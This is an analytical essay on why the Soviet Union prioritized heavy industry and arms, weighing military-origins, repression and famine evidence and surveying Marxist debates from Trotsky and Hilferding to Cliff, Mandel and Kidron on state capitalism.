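Many Western economists have explained the priority for heavy industry as a way to speed up growth. A country that wants more shoes in ten years can spend the first few years building machines that make other machines. Grigory Feldman, who worked at the state planning agency, published a mathematical model of this in 1928, in which the growth rate rises with the share of new investment going to producer-goods industries. According to the usual account, Preobrazhensky and Feldman worked out the strategy and Stalin carried it out.

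Kontorovich thinks Stalin wanted heavy industry because armies need steel, fuel and machines, and that he didn't need economists to persuade him. The dates support this view. The party gave priority to producer goods in December 1927, after milder statements in 1925 and 1926, and almost a year before Feldman's article appeared in November 1928. Preobrazhensky published his own argument for heavy industry in 1927, so it had little time to influence the policy. He also criticized the first plan for investing too much.

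Kontorovich adds that it would be odd for a government to pursue growth for its own sake. Governments normally want growth for some other purpose, such as welfare or power, and the First Five-Year Plan was disastrous for welfare. He cites many rulers who built heavy industry for military purposes without any help from growth theory. Peter the Great promoted metalworking and the manufacture of sails and gunpowder. In Japan, output of producer goods rose 83 percent between 1930 and 1936, while output of consumer goods rose only 33 percent. Kontorovich (2015) made the same case in the journal article *The Military Origins of Soviet Industrialization*.

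Soviet leaders usually named building socialism as their first aim and defense as their second, which is a difficulty for his argument. He answers that socialism was the easier of the two, at least in industry and trade. Private firms produced less than a tenth of industrial output in 1927, and the police could deal with them. The party could also change its definition of socialism, as it did in the 1930s when it decided that a socialist economy could keep money and some markets, but defense required equipment that worked, such as aircraft engines. He leaves collectivization out of this argument because forcing millions of peasants into collective farms was hard.

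Several historians of the period rejected the military explanation. Naum Jasny wrote in 1961 that industrialization was the drive's only aim, and that defense "was not a problem" when the drive began. In 1966 Maurice Dobb denied that military considerations had been major motives. According to Kontorovich, neither gave reasons, and both agreed that defense counted for more in the later plans. Alexander Erlich, who did give reasons, pointed out in 1960 that no war was in prospect in 1927 or 1928. He argued that leaders who expected war would hardly have chosen a plan that threw the economy and the countryside into disorder.

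Erlich's argument counts against the idea that Stalin was preparing for an imminent war, but not a distant one, since a government that expects war in ten years has time to build steel mills before it buys guns. Military spending was very low in the plan's first two years, which fits preparation for a distant war but also fits a plan unrelated to war. The order of the directives and the memory of the First World War make Kontorovich's account more convincing. According to Sokolov, the Soviet leadership had studied that war closely and concluded that a country's total resources decide a long conflict, so it must develop steel and machinery in advance. By the later 1920s the army's staff was pressing for forced industrialization.

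A military purpose doesn't prove that foreign threats forced the Soviet Union to industrialize. A firm buys machines because its competitor has them, but a government may arm because it wants to dominate its neighbors. Kontorovich complains that Western writers simply assumed Soviet motives were defensive. He lists other possible motives, including a belief in a final showdown with capitalism, a desire to help revolutions abroad and ordinary great-power ambition.

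Some writers, mostly Russian, have argued that Stalin built up his forces to conquer western Europe. In *The Dictator and Defense*, Harrison reports that the archives don't support this and that most qualified Western scholars reject it. He also finds little sign that generals and arms producers pushed Stalin into spending more than he wanted. Stalin decided every major question himself and kept the two groups from combining against him.

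### The war scare of 1927 and the threats after 1931

In May 1927 Britain broke off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders began to talk of war. But no country was planning to attack, and Harrison says Soviet leaders knew it. The great powers lacked either the means or the public support for a war.

The scare mattered because it revealed that many people might not defend the government in a war. Mikhail Kalinin, the head of state, told the Politburo, the party's top committee, that many peasants would not defend it with any enthusiasm. The secret police collected workers' remarks, including "If there's a war we'll kill the administration first, then we'll fight." The leaders remembered that military defeat had set off revolutions in Russia in 1905 and in 1917, when they had come to power themselves. The scare also let politicians call their critics traitors and gave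 the army a reason to ask for more factories.

So the fear was real even though the threat of 1927 was not. Stalin wrote about foreign agents in his private letters much as he did in public, which suggests that he believed in them. Harrison writes that for the Bolsheviks the foreign enemy was "an article of faith, not a testable ...". A lack of evidence could not reassure them, because it might mean that the enemy was hiding well. This weakens the comparison with business competition. Firm B's owner can see his rival's prices and stop worrying when they go up, but a government that expects attack whatever its neighbors do will arm against weak rivals as readily as against strong ones.

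The belief had some basis, since foreign armies had invaded during the civil war, and within a few years it became true. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931 and at first meant to take Soviet territory as well. Hitler began rearming Germany secretly when he took power in 1933, and by 1935 he could no longer hide the scale of it. The following figures, from *The Dictator and Defense*, show Stalin's response. The third column gives defense spending as a percentage of estimated wage incomes.

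| Year | Munitions bought (1937 = 100) | Defense spending | People sentenced by the security agencies | Of these, sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | … | 2.5% | 56,220 | 2,109 |
| 1930 | 12 | 2.5% | 208,069 | 20,201 |
| 1931 | 24 | 3.0% | 180,696 | 10,651 |
| 1932 | 51 | 5.3% | 141,919 | 2,728 |
| 1933 | 76 | 5.1% | 239,664 | 2,154 |
| 1934 | 77 | 5.0% | 78,999 | 2,056 |
| 1935 | 65 | 5.7% | 267,076 | 1,229 |
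| 1936 | 97 | 8.6% | 274,670 | 1,118 |
| 1937 | 100 | 8.7% | 790,665 | 353,074 |
| 1938 | 156 | 9.7% | 554,258 | 328,618 |
| 1939 | 240 | … | 63,889 | 2,552 |
| 1940 | 272 | 18.1% | 71,806 | 1,649 |

Arms purchases doubled in the year after Japan entered Manchuria, which supports Stalin's 1933 statement about the switch to weapons. They leveled off in the middle of the decade, then rose steeply from 1936. Defense took 8 percent of national output in 1937 and 17 percent in 1940, according to *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* (Harrison, 1994). Judged by its timing, the arms build-up is the best evidence of foreign compulsion in the whole period.

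It is weaker evidence about accumulation. When war came close at the end of the 1930s, the Soviet Union accumulated less, because arms took resources from investment as well as from consumption. Only the expectation of a distant war gives a government a reason to accumulate more, and in 1928 that expectation came largely from the leaders' own beliefs.

### Rearmament and repression

Stalin had enemies abroad and, he believed, at home. Discontented citizens might rise up if they expected foreign help, and a foreign power was more likely to attack if it expected to find collaborators. Harrison argues that Stalin therefore decided on military power and repression together. Military power worked mainly against foreign enemies and repression against domestic ones, but a strong army also discouraged opponents at home from hoping for a rescue, and repression left an invader with fewer people to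 help him. The two differed mainly in speed, since Stalin could step up arrests in a few weeks but needed years to build an army with modern weapons.

Harrison shows this with diagrams, and some invented numbers give the same result. Suppose each unit of military power gives a ruler 4 points of safety from invasion and 1 point of safety from revolt, while each unit of repression gives 1 point against invasion and 4 against revolt. If he needs 50 points against each threat, 10 units of military power and 10 of repression are enough. Then a foreign power turns hostile. He now needs 90 points against invasion and, because the news encourages his opponents, 60 against revolt. He can meet both needs with the fewest units by doubling military power to 20 and leaving repression at 10.

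But he can't double his army right away. While his military power stays at 10 units, he has only 40 of the 90 points he needs against invasion, and he must get the other 50 from repression. Preventing a revolt would take only 12.5 units of repression. The other 37.5 units fall on people who pose no serious danger to him, and he can stop this extra repression once the army has grown.

Harrison uses this to explain the Great Terror of 1937–38, when the security agencies sentenced more than 680,000 people to death. Stalin faced no serious opposition by then. Harrison argues that he was killing people who might turn against him in a future war. Vyacheslav Molotov, then the head of government, defended the killings on the same grounds many years later. The model also fits what happened in 1939, when sentences fell by almost nine-tenths while arms purchases kept rising. Executions rose sharply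 again in 1942, after the German invasion had taken Stalin by surprise.

The early 1930s fit the model less well. Japan's move into Manchuria was as sudden a threat as any Stalin faced before 1941, yet sentences fell in 1932, and death sentences fell by three-quarters. Sentences had surged in 1930, before any new foreign threat, when the government was driving peasants into collective farms and arresting those who resisted. The model also treats the army and the terror as separate tools, but in 1937 the terror reached the Red Army's commanders, and shooting generals destroyed some of the military power Stalin was trying to build.

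Harrison admits that the Great Terror has few clear parallels. He mentions Mao's Cultural Revolution and the Spartans, who secretly killed two thousand of their slaves in 424 BC after unexpected attacks by Athens. Many rulers have faced sudden foreign threats, but very few have responded by killing hundreds of thousands of their own people. He suggests that the civil war had worn away the moral limits that restrain most governments. If so, foreign danger helps explain when the terror came, but the willingness to carry it out came from the rulers and their history.

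### The pace and the famine

Foreign danger explains well why the Soviet Union moved resources into heavy industry and, after 1931, into arms. Almost any government in Moscow would have done some of this, including one led by Bukharin. Foreign danger explains the speed much less well. In 1931 Stalin demanded a 45 percent rise in industrial output, although output had risen only 25 percent the year before, against a target of 31 or 32 percent. By the end of 1932, according to the figures Stalin gave, industrial output had fallen to 56 percent of its 1928 level in the United States and 55 percent in Germany. In the shoe example, Firm A had switched off almost half its machines. Its owner could switch them on again, as Germany soon did, but Stalin pushed harder during the few years when the pressure to catch up should have eased.

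It isn't clear that the extra speed made the country stronger. The economy changed its structure fastest in the early 1930s but grew very little in those years. Four-fifths of the rise in income per head between 1913 and 1940 came from 1934 to 1937, after Stalin had announced a slower pace. Some of that growth came from factories begun under the first plan, so the rush was not all waste. But a less disruptive plan might have produced as much steel by 1941.

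Collectivization was partly meant to secure food for the army in wartime. In the First World War, peasants had kept back their food when there was nothing to buy with the money, and the towns had gone hungry. A collective farm had to deliver the state's share first, and its members lived on what was left, so the army could be fed even when peasants went hungry. But Harrison concludes that collectivization did little or nothing to cover the immediate costs of industrialization. Hungry peasants ate their animals' feed and then the animals, and the state had to build tractors to replace the horses.

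When the harvest failed in 1932, the government kept demanding grain, and about six million people died in the famine that followed. Officials never acknowledged it. In a speech in January 1933, Stalin quoted an American newspaper's warning that collectivization had brought Russia to the verge of famine, and dismissed it as not worth answering. No foreign power had forced the government to do any of this, and it made the country harder to defend. In 1927 the leaders had worried that peasants would not fight for them. By January 1932 the secret police reported that some peasants near Moscow called the collective farms a second serfdom and hoped that Japan would attack and set them free.

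## 1936–1948: Trotsky, Hilferding and Cliff on what drove the Soviet economy

By the mid-1930s the Soviet Union had become hard for Marxists to classify. Industry had no private owners, which looked like socialism, but workers had no control over the factories. Marxists argued mostly about what to call such a country and whether to defend it in a war, but each answer included a view of why the government invested so much and left people so little to consume.

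### Trotsky: a workers' state trying to catch up

In *The Revolution Betrayed*, written in exile in 1936, Trotsky argued that the Soviet Union was still a workers' state, though a degenerated one. The revolution had nationalized land, industry, transport and foreign trade, and Trotsky held that these property relations determined the country's class character. A bureaucracy had taken political power from the workers, but it had to defend state property because its power and income depended on that property.

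Trotsky reported that Soviet industrial output had grown about three and a half times since 1929, while American output had fallen by about a quarter. He gave most of the credit to public ownership and planning, which let the state concentrate its resources and equip new factories with the latest Western machinery. The country was industrializing in a hurry because it was so far behind. In 1935 it produced about 0.7 tons of coal per person, compared with almost 3 in the United States and almost 5 in Britain. It made half a pair of shoes per person, compared with about three pairs in the United States.

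On this view, any government of a poor and isolated country would have to pursue accumulation, and rivals make the task urgent. Trotsky considered invasion a danger, but he thought cheap goods arriving behind a capitalist army would be a far greater one. He guessed that the average American foundry worker produced five or more times as much as a Soviet one. If foreign steel could enter freely, Soviet mills would be in the position of Firm B.

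Trotsky did not think this pressure made the country capitalist. He traced the bureaucracy's power mainly to shortage. When there is too little for everyone and the state has to reward engineers and officers, somebody must take from the many and give to the few. The people who did this had become a caste of "specialists in distribution". He did not blame the bureaucracy on foreign danger, since defense, he argued in *The Dual Character of the Workers' State*, a chapter of the same book, requires military specialists but no privileged officer caste.

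Trotsky rejected the label "state capitalism" because Soviet officials owned no stocks or bonds and could not leave their positions to their children. He could imagine a country's capitalists pooling all their property in one company run by their state, which would divide the profits by bookkeeping instead of competition. He thought this would never happen, because the owners would quarrel and the state would be too tempting a target for revolution. He also expected the Soviet arrangement to end, either because the workers would overthrow the bureaucracy or because the bureaucrats would make themselves owners, since a director wants something he can bequeath. Aufheben's *What was the USSR* points out that this idea of a society in transition was important to Trotsky because it let him defend the same orthodox principles as Stalin and still criticize Stalin's rule thoroughly.

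His own evidence suggests a narrower aim than catching up with the West in general, which should have improved Soviet goods across the board. He found that goods were usually worse the nearer they came to the ordinary consumer, and that the greatest successes were in the war industries, where the army was the most influential and demanding customer. He explained some of this unevenness by the need to begin with the most important branches. But somebody had decided which branches were important, and the country was catching up in coal and steel while half the population went without new shoes.

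### Hilferding: an economy in the service of power

In 1925 Bukharin had attacked Hilferding's hopes for a peaceful, organized capitalism. By 1940 Hilferding had changed his mind about a good deal. That April he replied to R. L. Worrall, a British Trotskyist who held that Soviet officials were a capitalist class because they accumulated, as capitalists do. The reply appeared in a Paris journal published by Russian Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' old socialist rivals. According to Liebich (1987), it treated the Soviet Union as the forerunner of a new type of society, totalitarianism. Both sides of the exchange appear in *State capitalist or totalitarian state economy* (Worrall and Hilferding, 2019).

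Hilferding (1940), in *State Capitalism or Totalitarian State Economy*, replied that nearly every economy accumulates. Even an ideal socialist society would have to set aside part of its product to build more factories. Marx had used "accumulation" in a narrower sense that required profit, and Hilferding thought there could be no profit without private owners. In the Soviet Union a planning commission, not competition, decided what was made and how much was reinvested, and prices and wages served only to distribute the goods. He therefore concluded that the economy was not capitalist, but he would not call it socialist without democracy.

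He also denied that the bureaucracy ruled. It included everyone from postal employees to generals, and it had no way of making decisions as a group. Stalin had thousands of industrial managers shot during the purges, which would be surprising if they were the new masters of production. Hilferding concluded that a small circle around the dictator made policy according to its own ideas of what would preserve and strengthen its power, and that the economy served that purpose. Marxists had assumed that politics follows from economics, but he thought this relationship had been reversed.

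This explains decisions that foreign danger explains poorly, such as taking grain from starving peasants. But Hilferding said little about whom rulers need power against. If the likeliest threat is a foreign state with a bigger army, a dictator who cares only about keeping his position will have to do much of what that state does. Hilferding's premises therefore lead to competitive compulsion when rivals are strong. Their implications differ from those of Cliff's premises mainly when rivals are weak, because a ruler who fears his own people, or simply likes power, may still go on building tanks.

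### Dunayevskaya and James: capital inside the factory

Raya Dunayevskaya was an American Marxist, and C. L. R. James was a revolutionary from Trinidad who helped found Trotsky's Fourth International in 1938. Van der Linden's *Sovjetunionens klasskaraktär* lists both among the writers who saw the Soviet Union as a state-capitalist class society. They reached this view separately and then worked together.

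Dunayevskaya (1941) looked for capitalism in the factory. In *The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics is a Capitalist Society*, she argued that the means of production are capital if someone monopolizes them and the people who work with them have no control over them, whether the owner is a private person or the state. By this test, the Soviet worker's position was much like an American worker's. The quotas required a bricklayer to lay 16,000 bricks a day and a typist to produce 45 pages of 30 lines, with 60 strokes to the line. A factory worker earned 110 rubles a month and a director 1,200.

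In June 1940 the government demanded more work for the same daily pay, a method Western factory owners would have recognized. It lengthened the working day from seven hours to eight and told employers to raise quotas and cut piece rates in proportion. For example, a worker who had made 70 parts in seven hours at one ruble each would now have to make 80 in eight hours at 87.5 kopecks each, for the same 70 rubles.

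Dunayevskaya thought a backward country had to develop its industry one way or another. In Russia the revolution had done what a weak capitalist class could not. Once the workers lost control of the state, their daily work kept reproducing the relation between capital and labor. In this account, the drive to accumulate comes from who controls production, and would continue even if every foreign rival disappeared. She followed the essay with a longer statistical study, *An Analysis of Russian Economy* (Dunayevskaya, 1942), which covered the five-year plans, the pursuit of profit by individual enterprises and the effect of the world market on farming. When Soviet economists announced in 1943 that the law of value operated under socialism, she took it as confirmation of her view, as *The USSR as a Capitalist Society* (Kliman, 2016) recounts. She also took it as a warning that peace would bring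 Soviet workers no improvement.

Her evidence shows well how the state got more out of its workers, but it is much weaker on why the state used the proceeds to build blast furnaces. The pharaohs also drove their workers hard but built pyramids, so the pressure on workers does not by itself explain why the Soviet state put the proceeds into heavy industry.

### Cliff's first step: no law of value at home

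Cliff set out his theory in 1948, in a 142-page duplicated document. In *Trotskyism after Trotsky* he recalled that the new Communist governments of eastern Europe had helped prompt it. The Soviet army had overrun these countries at the end of the war, and their industries were passing to the state. If state ownership was enough to make a workers' state, as Trotsky thought, then an invading army could create one without the workers doing anything.

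Cliff, in *The Nature of Stalinist Russia*, began from his picture of the Russian economy as "one big factory" and agreed with Hilferding that no law of value operated inside it. He compared the division of labor within a tractor factory with the division between that factory and the steel plant supplying it. In the United States the two divisions differ in kind, because the factory and the steel plant are separate firms that bargain with each other. In Russia one authority directed both plants, so the difference was only administrative. Similarly, Ford could run its works as a single unit or split them up to simplify its accounts, and it would still be one company.

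The Soviet Union did have prices, and Cliff needed to explain their purpose. He called price "not the motor, but the transmission belt". A pharaoh could divide his slaves between the fields and the pyramids, and check the plan by counting them. A modern economy has too many kinds of machine, fuel and material for that, so planners need a common measure. Soviet prices had to follow real costs fairly closely to be useful.

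Labor power, the capacity to work that a worker sells for a wage, was the most awkward case. Marx had said that it becomes a commodity only when workers have nothing else to live on and are free to sell it for a limited time, changing masters if they like. Cliff argued that the freedom to change masters means little when the state is the only employer. Fines and compulsory "corrective labor" showed that workers lacked even a formally free contract.

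Cliff also argued that workers could not bid up their real wages, because the plan fixed the quantity of consumer goods in advance. If the plan provided goods worth 100 million rubles but bad planning led enterprises to pay out 120 million in wages, prices would rise by a fifth, officially or on the black market, and workers would go home with the same goods as before. In a market economy, the extra spending would in time bring more goods into the shops. Cliff acknowledged that wages could not stay below a physical minimum for long, and that the plan didn't fully control peasants' private plots or independent craftsmen.

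Cliff took a risk in conceding this, because Marx had built his account of capitalism on the sale of labor power, and critics would later ask how capitalism could exist without it. He accepted the risk because he thought nearly everyone who had written on the question, including those who called the Soviet Union capitalist, had looked only inside the country. Hilferding's conclusion followed logically from that starting point. Cliff concluded from the exercise that looking only inside the country could not explain what drove its economy.

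### His second step: one firm among others

Cliff wrote that Stalin decided on the division of labor inside Russia, but that "powers over which he has no control whatsoever" lay behind the decision. Those powers came from the world economy, which put pressure on the Soviet government as a market does on a factory owner. The owner of a shoe factory decides how to divide his workers between cutting and stitching, but competitors largely determine how many shoes each worker must turn out.

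He applied this to three quantities. The first is the rate of exploitation, the ratio of surplus labor to the labor that covers the worker's wage (12 pence to 60 at the start of the shoe example). The second is the amount of machinery and materials relative to wages, and the third is the share of labor that goes to producer goods rather than consumer goods. A government that feared being left behind would raise all three by squeezing wages, installing machines and putting its best resources into making more machines.

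Cliff claimed that the form of the pressure made no difference to this result. The government would have to cut costs by holding down wages and modernizing, whether foreign companies flooded the Soviet market with cheap goods or trade stopped altogether and the countries competed only in preparing for war.

Cliff argued that the pressure on the Soviet economy was mostly military, because Soviet industry was too backward to sell much abroad and the state's monopoly of foreign trade kept foreign goods out. Trotsky had feared cheap foreign goods more than invasion, but Cliff reasoned that such goods could not enter until a foreign army had broken the monopoly.

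As evidence Cliff gave figures for Soviet trade in current prices. Here they are as percentages of the 1913 level.

| Year | Exports | Imports | Total trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1924 | 22 | 19 | 21 |
| 1928 | 53 | 69 | 61 |
| 1930 | 69 | 77 | 73 |
| 1937 | 26 | 22 | 24 |

By 1937 the Soviet Union traded about a quarter as much as Russia had under the tsar, although Cliff estimated that industrial output grew about fivefold between 1928 and 1940. Means of production made up 90.9 percent of imports in 1937. Cliff pointed out that Trotsky had been wrong to predict, from 1925 onward, that trade with the capitalist world would grow.

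Soviet trade grew by about a fifth between 1928 and 1930, in the opening years of the first plan, and fell only afterward, when the Depression was cutting prices and trade everywhere. Soviet leaders may have withdrawn from the world market partly because it had collapsed. Still, the table supports the point Cliff most needed, that the Soviet Union traded too little to be under much pressure from foreign sellers. If competition explains its accumulation, it must be another kind of competition. The table can't show that military competition drove accumulation.

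Cliff also had to answer Trotsky's point that the bureaucrats owned nothing. He replied that law often lags behind economic change, and that officials passed on their privileges through connections and education instead of shares. If the state issued shares to all its officials, he argued, the planners would still face the same choices. He called the bureaucracy the purest "personification of capital". In a Western corporation, shareholders spend most of their dividends while the company reinvests the rest of its profits. In Russia, Cliff wrote, there were hardly any shareholders to pay, so more could go into accumulation, and pressure from world capitalism pushed that proportion up. Officials also spent money on themselves, but this mattered much less than accumulation.

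### Tanks in place of profit

The hardest part of the theory concerns what the Soviet state was trying to get. Marx's capitalist wants more value and doesn't care what he sells, as long as it has a use value, since nobody would buy it otherwise. In Cliff's example, a man with a million pounds can put it into shoes or cannon, and if each brings in £100,000 he has no reason to prefer one. The Soviet government cared a great deal about what it produced. It wanted tanks and aircraft because it could not have stopped an invasion with shoes of the same value.

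This seems to support Hilferding, who thought Worrall had confused value with use value. A state that plans for particular products looks like the opposite of a capitalist, and more like a socialist society, which would also plan this way. Cliff answered that the state wants tanks in order to hold its own against competitors, which is also why the capitalist wants profit. In his words, use values "while being an end, still remain a means". Because the rivalry is military, he argued, the law of value takes the form of its apparent opposite, a striving for use values.

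Cliff thought the same thing happened in the West, where it was harder to see. To Krupp, the German arms firm, guns and butter were both ways to make money, but to the German government the difference mattered a great deal. The government bought the guns with taxes and loans drawn from the whole economy, so the sale was mostly a way of spreading the cost. Had the state made the guns itself, as the Soviet state did, it would have been clear that this was not ordinary trade. Cliff later added that wartime governments had introduced technical improvements that monopolies and cartels had resisted in peacetime, because in war the customer wants as much as possible and cares little about the cost.

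Suppose a tank takes American workers 1,000 hours to build and Soviet workers 2,000. To match each American tank, the Soviet Union has to give up twice as much labor, which it could have used for housing or shoes. American productivity therefore affects how the Soviet Union uses its labor, even if it buys nothing from America. The comparison with the shoe firms isn't exact, because Firm B earns nothing for its extra half hour on each pair, while a tank that took 2,000 hours fights as well as one that took 1,000. The less efficient state loses consumption instead, and no market price measures the loss. Ernest Mandel and other Marxists would object that this is not the law of value. If they are right, Cliff has the wrong name for the mechanism, but the Soviet Union still has to use 2,000 hours of labor to match each American tank.

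### An illustration with two countries

To see how such pressure could work, suppose a rival country has an output of 200 and spends 6 percent of it, or 12, on arms. A poorer state has an output of 100. Assume that weapons cost both countries the same, and that the poorer state feels safe only if it spends as much as its rival. It must then also spend 12, but because its output is half as large, that is 12 percent of it, twice the rival's share.

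Military rivalry can force a country to build steel mills as well as tanks, because a larger economy reduces the burden of military spending. If the country's output reached 200 while the rival stood still, the same 12 would be only 6 percent. So it invests 25 a year to catch up, leaving 63 for consumption. If this investment makes output grow by 7 percent a year, catching up takes about ten years. If the rival grows too, it takes longer, and if both grow at the same rate, the country never catches up.

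| What the rival does | What the state does | Arms | Investment | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 12 on arms | Matches it and tries to catch up | 12 | 25 | 63 |
| Spends 24 on arms | Matches it and tries to catch up | 24 | 25 | 51 |
| Disarms | Still tries to catch up | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Disarms | Invests only to replace worn-out equipment | 0 | 10 | 90 |

If the rival doubles its arms, consumption falls to 51. The planners could keep consumption at 63 by cutting investment to 13, but then they would catch up more slowly and carry the heavy burden for longer. The pressures to arm and to accumulate conflict here, as they did in the Soviet Union at the end of the 1930s. Cliff wrote that war production would delay the building-up of industry.

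The theories lead to different predictions if the rival disarms. Trotsky gave reasons to expect a poor country to keep investing 25, since its people would still lack shoes and its industry would still be behind. For Hilferding, the outcome would depend on the ruler, who might even keep spending 12 on arms. Dunayevskaya would expect managers to keep pressing their workers as long as the workers had no control. On Cliff's theory, nothing would force the state to spend the 12 or to invest more than 10. The state would not need to fear the rival's cheap goods either, because a disarmed rival could not break the trade monopoly.

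But workers wouldn't necessarily get the 90 that goes to consumption, because officials could use it to build themselves palaces. Cliff wrote that if Russia had not had to compete with other countries, its division of labor would have been "absolutely arbitrary".

### Machines to make more machines

Cliff also forecast that a state that owned everything could make a boom last. In an ordinary boom, he argued, investment creates jobs and pushes up wages, which eventually cut into profits until investment collapses. A state that was the sole owner could hold wages down even with full employment. It could also keep capital out of consumer goods, so that factories mostly made machines for producing more machines.

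The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had described this possibility around 1900, and imagined it going so far that a single remaining worker tends all the world's machinery. Private capitalists could not do it, because some would always move into consumer goods when those became scarce and profitable. Cliff thought a state could, but only while it was catching up and still short of machines.

Cliff expected stagnation when the shortage ended. He took this from Bukharin, who had argued in the 1920s that a fully organized state capitalism would have no crises and would grow rather slowly, because it would produce only to satisfy its rulers' needs. Cliff expected hidden hardship instead of mass unemployment. Where a slump in the West put 20 percent of workers out of a job and halved living standards, a state-capitalist government could keep everyone employed but cut their hours by 20 percent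 and their wages by half.

A state in this position could raise living standards, let its officials consume more, or make more weapons. Cliff thought it "incontrovertibly" clear that it would choose weapons, because ordinary people had no control over production and tension among the great powers was growing. A victorious army could also seize wealth from other countries, while palaces for officials would bring in nothing. He also expected a developed Russia to return to the world market, both to escape its own stagnation and to get goods that its lopsided industry lacked.

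He called it "childish" to ask whether internal forces alone caused any of this. If accumulation was necessary, he wrote, it was only because capitalists compete with one another. But his explanation of the later stagnation relies heavily on who controls production at home and how little workers can consume. Foreign rivalry explains why a stagnating state would build weapons rather than palaces much better than it explains the stagnation itself.

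### What would end the compulsion, and what would count against the theory

The compulsion could end if one authority controlled all the world's production. Cliff took up Bukharin's imagined world trust and supposed that Stalin's bureaucracy had conquered the whole world. Exploitation would continue, but free of the law of value. Workers would be no better off, but no outside power would dictate how hard their rulers pressed them. Cliff saw no reason to think this could happen, and said that if it did, Marxism would have been wrong, because capitalism would have led to a new class society instead of socialism. A later edition of the book, *Russia* (Cliff), was milder and called such an empire very unlikely because of national and social conflicts.

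Cliff put his hopes in workers' revolution. His own reasoning, like Bukharin's in 1915, implied that the revolution would have to spread to other countries to remove the foreign threat. Cliff thought the revolution of 1917 had been defeated because it stayed isolated in a backward country.

The theory makes several claims that evidence could bear on.

| If Cliff is right | Evidence against him would be |
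|---|---|
| Arms and investment take more of output when rivals are stronger, and less when they are weaker | A government that keeps squeezing consumption after its rivals have weakened or disarmed |
| Trade rivalry and military rivalry push a state in the same direction | A country under strong commercial pressure but no military threat that feels no need to hold down wages and modernize |
| Growth stalls once the country has enough machinery by world standards | Growth that goes well beyond the most advanced capitalist countries |
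| Spare capacity then goes into weapons | Living standards that rise while arms take a shrinking share, with rivals as strong as ever |

Cliff himself proposed growth as a test of his theory. He wrote that if the Soviet system could develop production further than capitalism could, its rulers would have to be a new class and his theory would fail.

The years before 1941 partly support Cliff's claim about the effect of rivals' strength. Soviet arms purchases doubled after Japan moved into Manchuria, but Stalin pushed industry hardest while American and German factories stood half idle. Cliff could reply that the planners were looking ten years ahead, when those factories would be running again. That reply is reasonable for a slump of a few years. But if it were used to explain any amount of investment against any rival, however weak, no evidence about rivals could count against the theory.

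The phrase "absolutely arbitrary" causes a similar problem. If a government without rivals may do anything, it may also invest 25 out of 100, so a single case would not disprove Cliff's claim that only competition makes accumulation necessary. But the claim would be hard to reconcile with several such governments choosing to invest that much for generations.

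## 1950s–1990s: Is military rivalry a form of capitalist competition?

Cliff had to treat the arms race as a kind of capitalist competition, because by his own account nothing inside the Soviet Union made it capitalist. Most Trotskyists rejected this step. Their best-known economist, the Belgian Ernest Mandel, held to Trotsky's view that the country was a degenerated workers' state. Cliff's defenders mostly belonged to his own British organization, the International Socialists, which later became the Socialist Workers Party. *Debates in State Capitalism* (Kidron, Mandel and Harman, 2020) collects what the two sides wrote against each other in 1969 and 1990. They disagreed about whether preparing for war can change how a country produces in the way that selling goods does.

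### No goods pass between the rivals

Mandel defined capitalism by the sale of goods. In a 1969 pamphlet he gave the example of a shipload of shoes, whose owner must sell them before he can buy leather and pay wages for the next batch. Because he has to sell, he has to match other producers' costs. Soviet imports from the advanced capitalist countries came to less than 1 percent of national income, and Mandel thought it absurd that such a small share could determine how the whole economy worked.

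Mandel's pamphlet also has a thought experiment about General Motors. The department that makes car bodies doesn't sell them to the department that makes gearboxes, but the company is capitalist because it has to sell its cars. If the workers took it over, stopped selling cars to outsiders and produced for their own needs, the capitalists around them would want it back. The workers would then have to devote part of their output to arms and try to keep up with outside technology. Mandel accepted that this would happen whether the workers ran the company perfectly or "a hideous gang of foremen and engineers" had seized it. He denied that it would make the company capitalist, because there would be no sales, no slumps and no investment in pursuit of the highest profit.

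In Mandel's example, the workers at General Motors have abolished private ownership and the market, but rivals still influence how they use their labor. Mandel thus accepted that this pressure existed, but disputed what to call it and how strong it was. In *The Mystifications of State Capitalism* (Mandel, 1970), he called the low standard of living the main constraint on a poor workers' state and military defense a supplementary one.

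Michael Kidron, Cliff's brother-in-law and an economist in his group, had started the exchange with a hostile review of Mandel's textbook. Kidron argued that each unit of capital has to grow because the others are growing. Its managers need some measure of success, but he thought it was a detail whether they used money profits, like a Western company, or tons of output, like a Soviet ministry. The choice matters more than he allowed, because a Soviet mill could meet its target in tons with useless steel that a Western company couldn't sell.

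Harman (1969), in *The Inconsistencies of Ernest Mandel*, gave a fuller reply. He argued that selling goods is only the usual way in which producers force each other to change how they work, and that much of Western industry had already moved away from it. A monopoly has some control over its own prices, and a weapons maker works to a government order, which Lenin had said was not working for the market at all. Harman compared the law of value to gravity. An object falling through the air does not accelerate at exactly 32 feet per second per second, but anyone explaining its fall has to start from that figure. He added that Mandel's test, which judged countries by their trade, made Cuba look more capitalist than Russia, because Cuba was planning to produce 10 million tons of sugar a year to sell abroad.

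Harman then went further and claimed that the arms race related "every concrete act of labour" in Russia to labor in the rest of the world. Mandel argued that for this to be true, world prices and foreign wages would have to determine Soviet prices and wages in the long run, and investment would have to move to whichever branch was most profitable. Low productivity should also have kept the Soviet Union from industrializing, as Mandel thought it had in poor countries open to the world market. None of this was true of the Soviet Union, so Mandel is right on this point. But a country can be under strong pressure as a whole without that pressure reaching each of its factories.

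### The permanent arms economy

Kidron thought the arms race had also changed the West. His theory of the permanent arms economy begins with Marx's claim that competition makes firms spend more and more on machinery relative to wages. Marx thought only labor creates surplus value, so he concluded that this shift makes the rate of profit tend to fall.

Suppose a country's firms have 800 invested in machinery and 200 in wages, and make a surplus of 200, a return of 20 percent. If they put the whole surplus into more machinery and the next surplus is also 200, their return falls to 200 on 1,200, or 16.7 percent. If the state instead taxes away half the surplus to buy tanks, machinery rises only to 900 and the return falls only to 18.2 percent. Kidron believed that military spending drained off capital in this way and so prolonged the boom after the Second World War. Choonara, in *The monetary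 and the military*, quotes Kidron's estimate that from about 1950 arms had taken roughly half of Britain's investable surplus.

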